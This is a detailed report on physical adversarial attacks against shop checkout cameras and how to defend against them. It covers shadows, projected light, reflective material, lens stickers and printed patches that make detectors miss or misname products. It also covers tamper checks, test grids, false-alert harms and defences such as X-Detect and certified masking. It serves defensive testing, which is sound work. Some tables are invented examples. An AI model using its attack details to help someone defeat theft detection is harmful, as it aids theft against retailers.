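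A cast shadow darkens part of an object but hardly changes its colours. In the photographs that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) analysed for *Shadows can be Dangerous*, shaded areas kept 43% of their lightness on average. An attacker can cast such a shadow by blocking some of the light that reaches the object, without touching it. Zhong and colleagues used the model's confidence scores to search for an effective shadow, which took about 90 to 130 queries on average.

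Zhong and colleagues used simulated shadows to mislead one model on 98% of American road signs and another on 90% of German ones. They also cast real shadows on one sign outdoors and on four in a dark stairwell, and the models misread each sign in at least 95% of video frames. Five signs are a small sample, however many frames the videos contain. They report no success rate for shadows in random positions, so the results don't show how often an ordinary shadow would have caused the same errors.

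This attack needs one strong light source and works poorly with several, so shop lighting makes it harder. A ceiling with rows of lamps produces faint, overlapping shadows. A till beside a sunny window or under a single spotlight is closer to the conditions in the experiments. Lighter shadows reduce the effect without removing it. When the shaded area kept 70% of its lightness, the simulated attack still succeeded on 73% of the American signs and 67% of the German ones.

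The method couldn't make the model give a chosen wrong answer, which a thief would need to pay for a particular cheap product. The percentages don't apply to a shop because the models chose among 16 or 43 kinds of sign in images already cropped to the sign, whereas a product recogniser may have to find the item first and then choose among thousands of products.

(The "shadow attack" in the study by Na and colleagues is unrelated to cast shadows. The name refers to their digital tests of patches computed on a shadow model.)

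A projector can change how an object looks by adding light to it. It needs a clear line of sight to the object but no contact, and the pattern disappears when somebody switches the projector off. The object's own colour limits which colours can appear, so most colours projected on a red stop sign look reddish. In the best conditions for the attack, Lovisotto and colleagues made detectors miss a stop sign in over 99% of camera frames.

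Surrounding light weakens a projected pattern. Lovisotto and colleagues give the example of a projector that produces 2,000 lux, a measure of light per area, on a surface of one square metre. That is four times the roughly 500 lux in an office, but only a ninth of the roughly 18,000 lux on a sunny day. A shop lit like an office therefore lacks the protection against projected patterns that daylight gives a road sign.

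Other differences between a shop and a road would probably make a projected pattern less successful. A stop sign stays still, but a shopper turns and moves a product, so the pattern would keep landing on different parts of it. Customers and staff could also see the beam on a hand, a shelf or the counter. The road-sign experiments don't measure how much these differences would lower the success rate.

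### Reflective material and stickers on the lens

Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so it can look plain from most directions but very bright to a camera with a lamp beside it. An attacker would have to attach it to the product or place it nearby. Na and colleagues cite a 2024 study of retroreflective patches used against traffic-sign recognition at night, when a car's headlights shine from close to its camera. They didn't test how such material affects product recognition in their mock store.

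A checkout with a lamp next to the lens has a similar arrangement. The shop can test whether this causes errors by using its own foil packaging and shiny promotional stickers, which honest customers present every day. If there are many errors, moving the lamp away from the lens is likely to reduce those caused by both ordinary glare and deliberate use of reflective material.

A sticker on the lens affects every image from the camera. *The Translucent Patch* (2021) used blurred, partly transparent coloured spots to try to hide stop signs while leaving other road objects detectable. The spots mix with the scene as dirt on the lens would. The researchers put printed stickers on a webcam's lens and filmed a computer screen showing driving videos. The table gives the share of objects that the detector missed.

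| Cover on the lens | Stop signs | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Computed spots | 42% | 22% |
| Random spots | 21% | 19% |
| Plain red film | 93% | 83% |
| Plain cyan film | 99% | 82% |

Random spots account for half of the effect on stop signs and nearly all of the effect on other objects. Computing the spots therefore added about 22 percentage points to the effect on stop signs and two to the effect on other objects. Plain film hid more stop signs than the computed spots did, but it also hid most other objects, which a shop would soon notice.

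The attacker must reach the lens, and the researchers suggest this could happen before the camera is delivered. Shoppers can reach a camera on a trolley more easily than one on the ceiling, and cleaners or repair staff may have access to either. The researchers tested the attack by filming a screen, which is easier to control than a real scene. The result shows that a selective lens attack is possible, but does not give a useful estimate of how well it would work on a particular shop camera.

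### Why a checkout bay is easier to protect than an aisle

At a checkout bay, the shop controls the distance to the camera, the background and most of the light. It can also film the bay empty between customers. In an aisle, daylight changes, people block the view, and staff and shoppers move the products all day. *Enhanced Self-Checkout System for Retail Based on Improved YOLOv10* argues for training on real checkout images because a shop can simplify and stabilise the checkout environment.

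Comparing an aisle with an earlier image of it is difficult even for software designed for the purpose. *SceneDiff* (2025) tested a method for finding objects that had changed between two recordings of a scene. Large, cluttered scenes with repeated items, such as market shelves full of identical products, caused the most failures (11 cases). If somebody swaps one tin for an identical tin, there is almost no visible difference for the software to detect. Strong changes in lighting also reduced accuracy.

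*ShelfChange3D* (2026) reports more encouraging results for moved cameras. Its method, designed for retail shelves, still detected most changes when the camera had rotated by up to about 40 degrees, but was less accurate at larger rotations. The best version scored 93 out of 100 for mean average precision when its boxes had to overlap the true ones only loosely, and 48 when they had to match much more closely. Such a system could show staff which part of a shelf to inspect, but it locates changes too roughly to determine what happened to a single item.

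Fixed exposure is the first of two settings that make the bay more predictable. A camera on automatic exposure darkens the whole image when a white bag enters the view, so the product beside the bag looks darker although its lighting hasn't changed. In the projector experiments, the camera also needed several frames to adjust after each new colour appeared. With fixed exposure, a change in the brightness of the empty counter means that the light or the camera has changed. The setting suits a bay with steady lamps, but in an aisle with large windows it could leave images too dark in the evening and too bright at noon.

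The second is diffuse lighting, which passes through a broad, frosted surface and reaches the product from many directions. It softens shadows and spreads reflections over a larger area, so they are less likely to hide a patch of print. If the bay is bright enough, it also reduces the contrast of light cast by a projector or spotlight. A curved bottle or foil packet may still produce glare, so the shop should check the bay with its shiniest products.

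### Checking the camera against a reference image

A camera-tamper check looks for signs that somebody has moved, covered or altered a camera. In the simplest version, the shop takes a reference image when the camera is clean and correctly installed. Every morning, the software photographs the empty bay and compares the new image with the reference.

The kind of difference helps staff find the cause. If fixed marks at the corners of the bay have all shifted, the camera has probably moved. If the whole image is darker, a lamp may have failed. A loss of contrast in one area suggests dirt or a sticker on the lens, or a fault in the bay itself. Staff can clean the lens and repeat the photograph to distinguish harmless dirt from most other causes.

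The software should report the largest change in any part of the image as well as the average change, because an average can hide a small alteration. Suppose the software divides the picture into 100 equal tiles and a sticker changes the brightness of two of them by 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 98 change by 0.01 because of normal variation in the lamps. The average change is 0.016, which may be within the normal day-to-day range, but the two affected tiles stand out.

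Comparing each image with an approved reference image catches gradual changes that a comparison with the previous day's image would miss. If dust changes a tile by 0.01 a day and the limit is 0.05, the comparison with the reference raises an alert on the sixth day, while the comparison with the previous day's image never does. For the same reason, the system should not replace its reference automatically. The shop should approve a new one after a planned change, such as new lamps, and keep the old one.

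Systems that retrain themselves on recent footage can come to treat a slow change as normal. Yao and colleagues limit this by keeping the alarm thresholds fixed and mixing known examples of abnormal behaviour into every round of training.

A morning photograph won't catch a shadow or projection that lasts for a few seconds in the afternoon. The software can watch fixed parts of the bay during each scan and ask for a rescan if their brightness changes sharply, but this still misses a beam that falls only on the product. An active check changes something on purpose, such as switching a lamp off and on, and tests whether the image responds as expected. *The Translucent Patch* recommends anomaly detection and active sensor checks as subjects for further research but tests neither, so a buyer should ask a vendor for detection rates measured with real dirt, covers and camera movements.

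### A test grid for light, angle and occlusion

Conditions that are harmless one at a time can cause errors together, so a tester needs a grid that covers their combinations. The smallest useful grid has two light levels, two angles and two levels of occlusion (how much of the product is blocked from view). The shop should choose values that occur in normal use, such as the dimmest light recorded at any of its tills.

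In this invented example, the tester places one product 60 times in each of the eight combinations and counts correct readings.

| Light | Label | Nothing covered | One-third covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Facing the camera | 60 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Normal | Turned by 45 degrees | 59 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Dim | Facing the camera | 59 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Dim | Turned by 45 degrees | 57 of 60 | 18 of 60 |

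The system is right in 427 of 480 placements (89%), but under one combination of conditions it is right only 30% of the time. A tester who starts from normal conditions and changes one thing at a time would miss this problem, because the system gets 59 of 60 readings right in each of those tests. One likely explanation is that the system can use either the label or the package's shape, and only this combination prevents it from using either.

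The average also changes with how common each combination is:

accuracy in the shop = Σ (share of items in a combination × accuracy in that combination)

If the failing combination applies to 2% of items and the other seven share the rest equally, accuracy in the shop is about 96%. That is a fair estimate when errors are unintentional. But as with weak products, a person who knows about the weak combination can choose it every time, and would succeed in 70% of attempts. The test report should therefore include the worst result as well as the overall accuracy.

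Small samples can make chance differences between test conditions look meaningful. *RAGrasp* (2026) tested a robot's ability to grasp objects at four camera angles in normal and weak light, with ten trials per combination. The robot succeeded in 37 of 40 trials in normal light and 35 of 40 in weak light. *RAGrasp* attributes the additional failures at oblique angles to weak light, but a difference of two trials could easily be chance. The test layout is a good model for a shop, but ten trials per combination are enough to find only large failures.

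A shop can save time by testing in two stages. Placing each of 20 products ten times in each of the eight combinations takes 1,600 placements, or about 13 hours at half a minute each. The tester then makes 60 new placements for every combination with two or more errors. A combination with a true accuracy of 30% has almost no chance of passing the first stage. One with a true accuracy of 80% still has a 38% chance of passing, so the most expensive products should go straight to 60 placements.

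The same grid is also useful for testing printed patches and their control stickers, because Na and colleagues varied the light and angle in their physical tests but gave no success rate for each condition. For a few products, the tester should also repeat the grid with a slightly dirty lens and with the camera turned a few degrees. The results show how large a change the morning check has to detect. For example, if accuracy starts to fall when the camera turns three degrees, a check that raises an alert only at five degrees is too lenient.

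## Tracing the effect on loss-prevention alerts

The barcode sets the price at a self-checkout, so when the vision model misidentifies a product, it usually does harm only by preventing an alert that staff needed or raising one against an honest customer. Which error occurs depends on which model output the alert uses.

### What each alert depends on

A missed-scan alert goes off when the camera system registers an item and the till has no matching scan. In some systems an object detector finds the item, so the alert depends on whether the detector's confidence in the item's box stays above a threshold, not on which product the item is identified as. Other systems classify the shopper's movements. HuffPost's *Self-Checkout Headaches May Be Putting Walmart Workers Too Close To Shoppers* (2020) describes Everseen's system as comparing the motions of shoppers and items with the scans at the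 till. A movement classifier may register that something went into the bag even when a detector can't find the item. A printed pattern on a package could affect the two designs very differently, which is a reason for buyers to ask which one a product uses.

A mismatch alert goes off when the scanned code doesn't match the item in the image. It depends on the class scores, or on the similarity scores in a catalogue search, and on the rule for how large a mismatch must be to trigger an alert. It also requires a bounding box, because without one there is no product to compare with the code.

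A suspicious-movement alert depends mainly on what the system detects about the shopper. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (Yagersew, 2026) describes one such system. A detector draws boxes around people and objects, a tracker links each person's boxes from frame to frame, and a pose model estimates the positions of joints such as the wrists and hips. If a person lingers and shows at least one further sign, such as a hand moving towards the body, the system sends five frames to a vision-language model. The model returns "confirmed", "uncertain" or "normal", and either of the first two raises an alert. If the detector misses the person at the start, the vision-language model never receives the frames.

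Exit alerts combine a shopper's movements with the payment record. Grocery Gazette's *Retailers are spending billions fighting shrink, but are they finally getting smarter* (2026) lists checkout skipping among the events that shops try to detect, and Scandit (2026) adds abandoned transactions and goods left in the trolley. The system can flag an abandoned transaction by detecting only that the shopper has left without paying, but it must also detect a product to flag goods left in the trolley.

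### How each error changes each alert

The table assumes that the error concerns a product and that the system still detects the shopper correctly.

| Error | Missed-scan alert | Mismatch alert | Movement or exit alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Suppressed | Suppressed | Unaffected if it uses only the shopper's movements, suppressed if it needs to detect the product |
| Creating | Wrongly raised | Wrongly raised if the software pairs the false item with a scan | Unaffected if it uses only movements, wrongly raised if the false item counts as unpaid |
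| Altering | Unaffected | Suppressed if the wrong name matches a switched barcode, wrongly raised if the barcode is the item's own | Usually unaffected |

An altering error can also leave a mismatch alert in place but make it name the wrong product. If a shopper scans a milk barcode for a bottle of wine and the system identifies the wine as orange juice, the alert still goes off. The attendant then looks for a carton of juice, doesn't find one, and may clear the alert.

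Whether the system raises an alert can depend on how its software matches items with scans. Suppose a shopper scans three of four items, and the camera detects the unscanned item but misses one of the scanned ones. A system that compares totals counts three items and three scans, so it raises no alert. A system that pairs each scan with the item passing at that moment would detect an item without a scan. The tester should therefore include baskets in which the camera misreads a product that the shopper scanned.

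In Yagersew's system, product detection errors can also affect the movement alert. The software infers a pickup when an object near a shopper disappears from the detector's output. A product that is detected only intermittently could therefore register as a series of pickups, which would send more frames to the vision-language model. That model analyzes the images again and may reject the alert.

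### Why video helps, and when it doesn't

A missed-scan alert can still trigger when the detector misses the item in some frames. As the shopper moves an item, its angle and lighting change and the hand uncovers other parts of the package, so a detector that fails in one frame may succeed in the next. How much this helps depends on whether the errors in different frames are independent.

In the mock store, printed hiding patches made the detector miss snacks in 69.1% of frames. If errors were independent, the chance of missing an item in all of ten frames would be

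0.691¹⁰ = 0.025, or 2.5%

If the errors were fully correlated, the detector would miss the item in all ten frames or in none, and the chance would stay at 69.1%. Errors caused by a static pattern fall between these extremes, because the pattern moves with the package and stays in view, but the angle and light change.

A simple model covers the cases in between. Let *m* be the share of frames in which the detector misses the item, and *r* the chance that it finds the item in the next frame after missing it. Then

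chance of missing the item in all of *n* frames = *m* × (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻¹

With *m* fixed at 69.1%, the result depends heavily on *r*.

| Chance of a detection after a miss (*r*) | Missed in all of 10 frames | Missed in all of 150 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 30.9% (independent errors) | 2.5% | Practically 0% |
| 5% | 44% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 63% | 15% |
| 0% (fully correlated errors) | 69.1% | 69.1% |

More time in view helps greatly if the detector occasionally recovers, but not if it never recovers. Na and colleagues report averages over 150 frames for each product, and *r* can't be calculated from those averages. Their results also varied between products, so part of the 69.1% probably comes from some products being much easier to hide than others.

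Many systems ignore a detection in only one frame, because it could be a reflection or a passing hand. If the software must detect the item in at least five of ten frames, a 69.1% per-frame miss rate with independent errors would suppress the alert in 83% of cases, compared with 2.5% if one frame is enough. The stricter rule prevents some false alerts but loses much of the benefit of having several frames in which to detect the item.

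Sampling frames can also remove that advantage. Yagersew tested the vision-language model on five evenly spaced frames from each of 169 staged clips. The model flagged 51 of the 86 clips that showed shoplifting, and Yagersew attributes the misses to concealment that happened between the sampled frames.

Testers must therefore measure whole transactions, not single frames. They should run each one from the first item to payment, with the shop's normal software settings, and record whether an alert went off before the customer left. These invented results show the number of alerts in 60 transactions of each kind.

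| Transaction | No sticker | Random pattern | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item left unscanned | 56 | 54 | 21 |
| Every item scanned | 2 | 3 | 15 |

The patch suppresses more than half of the alerts that should go off. It also causes false alerts in a quarter of the honest transactions, perhaps because the detector loses an item and finds it again, so the software counts it twice. A test that included only unpaid items would have missed these false alerts.

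### Models that detect people and classify actions

Na and colleagues report that person detectors were among the earliest targets of physical patch attacks. Tests by Zheng and colleagues showed that some newer detectors are still vulnerable to them.

These results show that a movement alert can fail before any model has classified the movement, but they don't measure how often this would happen in a shop. A shop may film the same person with several cameras for many minutes, and the person has to disappear from enough of that footage for the alert to fail. But even a short gap can matter if the tracker then treats the shopper as a new person and loses the record of what they picked up. Testers can measure the effect of these gaps with ordinary obstacles, such as pillars and other customers, before they consider a deliberate attack.

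Yagersew's results for classifying actions measure ordinary errors. The vision-language model wrongly flagged 6 of the 83 normal clips, and 89.5% of its alerts were correct. That percentage would be much lower in a shop, where theft makes up far less than half of what the cameras film. Yagersew expects the live system to catch more thefts than the model caught in the test, because it would choose frames around a suspicious movement. But the test gave the clips directly to the last stage, so it didn't measure how many thefts the detector, tracker or trigger would miss. An action classifier is a trained model, so it presumably has weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but results for person detectors don't show how serious those weaknesses are.

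It is unclear whether anyone has published an independent adversarial test of a commercial loss-prevention product. Na and colleagues describe security studies of unmanned stores as scarce. Their mock store did not use a commercial loss-prevention product, and neither did the shopping platforms that Liu and colleagues tested. A buyer should ask the vendor for any independent test report. If there is none, the buyer should ask for permission to commission a test and publish the results.

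### False alerts as a harm

Each false alert takes up a customer's time and often an employee's. Suppose one attendant receives 60 alerts an hour and spends 40 seconds on each, for a total of 40 minutes. If false alerts raise the number to 90, the attendant is busy for the full hour, with no time left to watch for theft, and a queue forms whenever two alerts arrive close together.

*Working on the 'Front Line' of Retail Self-checkout* (ECR Retail Loss, 2022), a survey of more than 6,000 employees at nine retailers, found that self-checkout staff were already under this kind of pressure. Of those surveyed, 56% said weight alerts occurred many times an hour, 59% usually worked alone, and 63% either couldn't cope with the number of machines they supervised or could cope only when the shop was quiet. The survey doesn't establish how many of the weight alerts were false. Everseen helped to fund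 it and has a commercial interest in replacing weight alerts with cameras. That is a reason to be careful with the survey's comparison of the two technologies, but it is unlikely to explain the reported workload.

Alert fatigue occurs when staff receive so many false alerts that they stop taking alerts seriously. NCR Voyix, which sells checkout systems, says that staff may respond to a weight alert without fixing the problem that caused it. A shop can measure how often this happens by comparing a sample of cleared alerts with the saved video. Fatigue also makes errors that create false alerts more harmful than they appear in laboratory tests, because an attendant who has dismissed ten false alerts may also dismiss a correct one.

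Customers react to false alerts too. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way*, a study of self-checkout and customer incivility, describes workers dealing with constant false alarms and customers angry at being accused of theft. In the ECR Retail Loss survey, 32% of respondents reported violence or verbal abuse at least weekly, and those who supervised more machines reported it more often. Busy shops may have both more machines and more conflict, so the survey can't show how much of the abuse comes from false alerts.

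### The complaints at Walmart in 2020

The best-documented staff complaints concern Everseen's missed-scan system at Walmart, which was in more than 2,000 of the chain's stores by early 2020, according to HuffPost. In internal emails seen by HuffPost, corporate employees discussed legitimate scans that the system had flagged as missed. The pandemic made these errors more serious because each one brought an employee closer to a customer. Slashdot's *Walmart Employees Complain Its Anti-Shoplifting AI Is Buggy, Inaccurate, and Dangerous* quotes a *Wired* report that a corporate manager asked in April whether Walmart should switch the system off.

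Employees also sent *Wired* a video in which the system missed staged thefts worth $100 in total. In Fox Business' *Walmart says employee complaints about AI technology are a non-issue*, a spokesman said Walmart had confidence in the system, had recently improved it, and considered it the best option for customers. He added that employees could ask customers to step back while they fixed a problem. Walmart also told HuffPost that its data didn't show a problem.

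Walmart and Everseen declined to discuss the system in detail with HuffPost, so outsiders can't check either side's account. The emails and the video are good evidence that both false alerts and missed items occurred, but they don't show how often. According to Osborne Clarke, Walmart had earlier said losses fell in stores with missed-scan detection, which could be true even if the system raised many false alerts.

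The complaints are now six years old and are weak evidence of how accurate current products are. In 2020 Walmart was reportedly developing its own system, which might replace Everseen's. OKDiario's *Walmart confirms its strategy of freezing self-checkout lanes to curb theft* (2026) reports that the company's privacy notice still allows for cameras at checkouts to deter theft, and that a missed scan can now lead to a stopped transaction, a visit from staff or, in some cases, a call to the police. It doesn't identify the supplier or give an error rate. If the report is right, a false alert can have more serious consequences than a request to rescan an item.

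### When staff challenge the wrong customer

Recent British cases involving facial recognition, which compares shoppers' faces with a watchlist rather than recognising products, show what can happen after an alert reaches staff. In August 2026, managers at a Sainsbury's store in London made a man leave after he had scanned his shopping, refusing to serve him. IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Chain Suspends Live Facial Recognition Scanners* reports that Sainsbury's apologised, blamed staff handling and suspended the system at that store. Facewatch, the supplier, said its alert had been correct. The customer says he saw his face circled in red on a monitor as he left, so it is unclear what the system had shown the managers.

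Facewatch claims 99.98% accuracy. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* notes that this figure covers the matching software and a human check, but not what shop staff do after an alert. Facewatch sent British retailers 297,433 alerts in the first half of 2026, so even rare staff mistakes could affect many people. Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reports a later case in which staff mistook a customer for someone the system had flagged, escorted her out and banned her from every branch.

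Even when a missed-scan alert is correct, the attendant can also challenge the wrong customer by going to the neighbouring till. The alert should therefore show the till number, the item and a short clip, and the shop should count wrongly challenged customers separately from wrong alerts.

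## Choosing defences for the vision model

If a shop's tests show that some products are vulnerable to attack, it can strengthen the vision model itself. Researchers have tried four main approaches: training the model on attacked images, finding and erasing patches before an image reaches the model, comparing the answers of two models, and using certified methods, which guarantee a result for patches up to a stated size.

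Ordinary remedies should be tried before special defences. If a control sticker causes most of the errors that a computed patch does, as random noise did when Na and colleagues hid snacks from Faster R-CNN, the detector may mostly need more training images of partly covered packages. A special defence is worth adding where the computed patch causes far more errors than the control.

| Approach | Extra cost | Main blind spot |
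|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked images | Longer training, but no extra time per image | Patches unlike those in the training set |
| Finding and erasing patches | Another model, taking from under 0.1 seconds to half a minute per image | Natural-looking patches, and busy labels that resemble patches |
| Comparing two answers | A second model or several extra runs | Patches that mislead both models |
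| Certified methods | Dozens of runs per image or more | Patches beyond the stated size or number, and look-alike products |

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers compute patches against the current model, paste them onto training images that keep their correct product names, and train the model again. They may repeat the cycle several times, since each new version has new weak points. The finished detector takes no longer to run than before, which suits the small computer in a trolley. *PBCAT* (2025) uses this approach to defend object detectors against physical attacks. Ad-YOLO is a variant in which the detector learns "adversarial patch" as an extra class and draws a box around the patch.

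Both versions depend on the patches in the training set. A patch can also appear almost anywhere on a package, and *IPG* (2025) lists this variety of positions as one of the difficulties of training.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much a wider training set helps by retraining Ad-YOLO on a collection they built with 94 types of patch, then testing how well detectors still found people. Under one type of patch from the training set, average precision rose from 67 to 72 out of 100. Under two types missing from the training set, it rose from 8 to 38 and from 18 to 22, so variety helped against unfamiliar patches, but very unevenly. A chain could run the same experiment on its own packaging by leaving one kind of patch out of the training images and testing on it.

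### Finding and erasing patches

Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a second model to mark the pixels of a suspected patch, then removes them before detection. Its developers trained that model on attacked images, so SAC also relies on new patches resembling those in its training data. NutNet and PAD look for more general signs of a patch. NutNet rejects blocks of the image that don't resemble clean pictures, and PAD looks for areas that differ from their surroundings in content and texture.

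Zheng and colleagues tested these defences on 11 detectors with patches meant to hide people.

| Defence | Average precision under attack | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | None |
| SAC | 61 | 0.04 seconds |
| Ad-YOLO | 63 | 0.06 seconds |
| PAD | 76 | 32 seconds |
| NutNet | 77 | 0.07 seconds |

NutNet looks like the best choice only if the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Under adaptive attacks, PAD was the most robust of the defences that locate patches, while SAC was easy to bypass and NutNet became less effective. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resilience to its large, complex model, which makes it hard to calculate how to change a patch to evade detection. But PAD is far too slow for a live checkout.

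Patches that resemble ordinary pictures are harder to detect but do less damage. Against two attacks of this kind, SAC raised average precision by less than 0.2 points, while PAD raised it by 10 and 13 points. Without any defence, these patches left average precision above 70, compared with 34 to 44 for three more conspicuous patches.

The bright colours and dense patterns on retail packaging can resemble a patch. In physical tests, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches, and a busy label could presumably cause the same mistake. Erasing the label may also remove the only words that distinguish two flavours. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor how often its software identifies the product correctly after erasing, as well as how many patches it finds. In the benchmark, the defence that located patches most accurately was not the one that best restored detection.

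*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) redraws suspected areas instead of blanking them. An image generator divides the picture into a checkerboard and redraws half of the squares, using the other half as context, then does the reverse. The software compares the two pictures pixel by pixel, separates small differences from large ones, and keeps the redrawn pixels where the difference is large.

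In an indoor test with a printed patch on a person, YOLOv3 failed to detect the person with high confidence in 99% of frames without the defence and 20% with it. Untargeted creating attacks on three detectors succeeded in 42% of cases without the defence and 25% with it. But the sorting step always produces a "large" group, so the software redraws part of the picture even when there is no patch. This matters little for recognising a person, but the generator could redraw the flavour strip on a yoghurt pot with plausible, incorrect print.

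### Comparing two answers

A second model can check the detector's output without information about what patches look like. If the detector identifies an item as milk and the second model identifies it as wine, the software raises an alert.

If two models each misread 2% of untampered items, and their errors are independent and produce different wrong names, they will disagree on about 4% of those items. If a patch that fools the first model makes the second give the same wrong name in 10% of cases, comparing their answers will catch the other 90% of these attacks. A more similar second model would probably reduce false alerts, but it would also make the patch more likely to work on both.

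DetectorGuard compares the output of an object detector with that of a segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to each object. It raises an alert if the segmentation model finds an object where the detector has drawn no box. This works for hiding attacks, but an altering attack leaves the object's outline intact, so there is no such mismatch. Hofman and colleagues therefore consider DetectorGuard unsuitable for smart trolleys.

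### How a certified method works

Certified methods come with a proof that, if a test photograph passes a particular check, no patch up to the stated size can change the method's answer, whatever its pattern or position. The best-known certified method is double masking, which PatchCleanser introduced in 2022 and PatchCURE made faster in 2024. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rule.

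In a hypothetical example, a cropped picture shows a wine bottle with a patch that makes the model classify the bottle as milk. The software has nine square masks, arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever the patch is.

1. The software runs the model on the uncovered picture and gets "milk".
2. It applies each mask in turn. Seven of the masked pictures still give "milk". One mask covers half the patch and gives "orange juice", and another covers all of it and gives "wine".
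3. For each answer other than "milk", the software keeps that mask in place and adds each of the other eight. With the "wine" mask in place, all eight pictures give "wine", so the software returns "wine". The "orange juice" mask fails this test, because adding the mask that covers the patch changes the answer to "wine".

The guarantee requires a check on the clean picture. The model has to answer "wine" under every single mask and every pair of masks, which makes 9 + 36 = 45 pictures. If it does, no patch of the permitted size can succeed. Once a mask covers the whole patch, the picture is identical to the clean one under the same mask, so "wine" always passes the third step. A wrong answer always fails, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores "wine". (If the uncovered picture already gives "wine", no wrong answer can replace it.)

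The number of masks depends on their size. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, give the number needed along each side as

masks per side = L / (m − p), rounded up

where L is the width of the picture, m the width of a mask and p the width of the largest patch. For a picture of 224 pixels and a patch of 32, masks of 107 pixels need three per side, or nine in all, but each hides nearly a quarter of the picture. Masks of 64 pixels hide only 8%, but the method needs 49 of them, and the full check takes 1,225 pictures.

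### What the certified numbers mean for a shop

Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that the method identifies correctly and for which the guarantee holds. These results are for ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, and a patch covering about 2% of the picture.

| Method | Tested by | Accuracy without a patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | Zhou and colleagues | 81.4% | 53.4% |
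| MRCert | Zhou and colleagues | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| PatchCleanser | Lyu and colleagues | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask | Lyu and colleagues | 84.5% | 75.5% |

CertMask's figure needs independent confirmation. CertMask uses a single round of masks, arranged so that a fixed number of them, say six, cover any patch. If exactly six masked pictures agree on an answer, the software returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the majority answer. Suppose the product is wine and there are 30 masks, and seven pictures give "wine" while 23 give "milk". Neither answer appears exactly six times, so the software would return "milk". The rule as Lyu and colleagues describe it therefore doesn't seem to guarantee the right answer.

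The percentages for double masking come from clean photographs whose correct names the researchers knew. In a shop, an item may already have a patch on it when the camera films it. When Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 photographs with patches of this size, the unprotected model got none right. PatchCURE got 62% right but could not certify any of those answers. MRCert, which combines up to four masks, certified the correct answer for 25% of the photographs. For patches half as wide, it certified 35% of the photographs in which the patch had fooled the model.

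Certification works better when the categories are few and distinct. PatchCURE's certified accuracy was 94% on a test with only ten categories. Certification works poorly for products that look alike. If two yoghurt pots differ only in the strip that names the flavour, a mask over that strip hides the difference, so the model gets at least one pot wrong and the method can't certify both. A better model wouldn't help, because replacing the strip turns a picture of one pot into a picture of the other.

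These methods classify a picture of a single object. For products in a trolley, a detector would first have to find each one, and a hiding attack could prevent that before the certified step began. The methods are better suited to a till where items pass a fixed camera one at a time.

Certified defences for detectors also exist, but their guarantees hold only under strict conditions. ObjectSeeker covers hiding attacks and assumes only one patch per picture. Ma and colleagues tested it on photographs that mostly contained several patches, and its mean average precision over two detectors was 0.50, against 0.70 for the same detectors undefended. Several patched products in one trolley would also break the one-patch assumption.

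A defence can also guarantee an alert instead of a corrected product name, which may be enough at a checkout with an attendant. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to some photographs that the model gets wrong even without a patch.

### X-Detect on a smart trolley

Hofman and colleagues built and tested X-Detect on a smart trolley, which makes it the most relevant of these defences for a shop. The journal version appeared in *Machine Learning* in 2024.

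They first photographed 20 products with the trolley's own cameras. The Superstore dataset has 2,200 of these images, 1,600 for training and 600 for testing. They made 17 patches from pictures of cheap products, using two existing attack methods, and recorded 1,700 videos in which an expensive product with a patch goes into the trolley. An equal number of videos show products without patches. An attack succeeded if the model kept the box around the product roughly in place but identified the product as a cheap one. This is an altering attack, which they call a "creation attack".

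X-Detect identifies the product again in two ways and raises an alert if the result differs from the detector's. The first check cuts the product out of its background and compares it with ten stored examples of each product. It looks for small distinctive details, such as the corner of a letter, that appear in both pictures. It then chooses the most common product name among the seven most similar examples. The shop can add a product by storing new examples, without retraining this check.

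The second check makes blurred, sharpened, darker or noisier copies of the scene, or alters it in similar ways, and runs the shop's own detector on each copy. It then adds up each product's probabilities across the copies and chooses the product with the highest total. An attacker computes a patch for one particular process, so both checks should weaken the patch by changing that process.

The two checks can also be used together. One version combines their probabilities in a vote. A two-stage version runs the altered-copy check first and the cut-out check only if the first raises an alert.

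The table gives the share of attacks that changed the product's name, then each defence's detection rate and false positive rate.

| What the attacker knows about the detector | Successful attacks | Ad-YOLO | SAC | X-Detect, vote | X-Detect, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80% | 13% / 0% | 40% / 32% | 92% / 0% | 88% / 0% |
| Its architecture | 74% | 11% / 0% | 37% / 38% | 88% / 0% | 78% / 0% |
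| Its general algorithm | 33% | 13% / 0% | 39% / 32% | 85% / 0% | 76% / 0% |
| Nothing | 28% | 10% / 10% | 45% / 42% | 85% / 4% | 75% / 2% |

Ad-YOLO missed nearly all the attacks, and SAC flagged ordinary videos almost as often as attacked ones. Hofman and colleagues implemented both defences themselves, and the results may partly reflect how different the patches in the trolley were from those the defences were trained on. The gap is still too large to dismiss, especially since SAC protected person detectors much better in the benchmark.

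The detection rates include only attacks that had already fooled the detector. When the attacker had full knowledge, 80% of attacks succeeded and the vote missed 8% of those, so 6.4% of all attempts changed the name without an alert. When the attacker knew only the architecture, the figure was higher, at 8.9%.

The 0% false positive rate reported in the abstract holds in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, with an unknown detector, the rates were 4% for the vote and 2% for the two-stage version. An attacker's knowledge can't affect a video without a patch, so the difference must come from the detectors, which the team changed between scenarios. A shop that adds X-Detect to its own detector would therefore need to measure the rate again. The 0% is also rounded, so the true result could be just under 0.5%.

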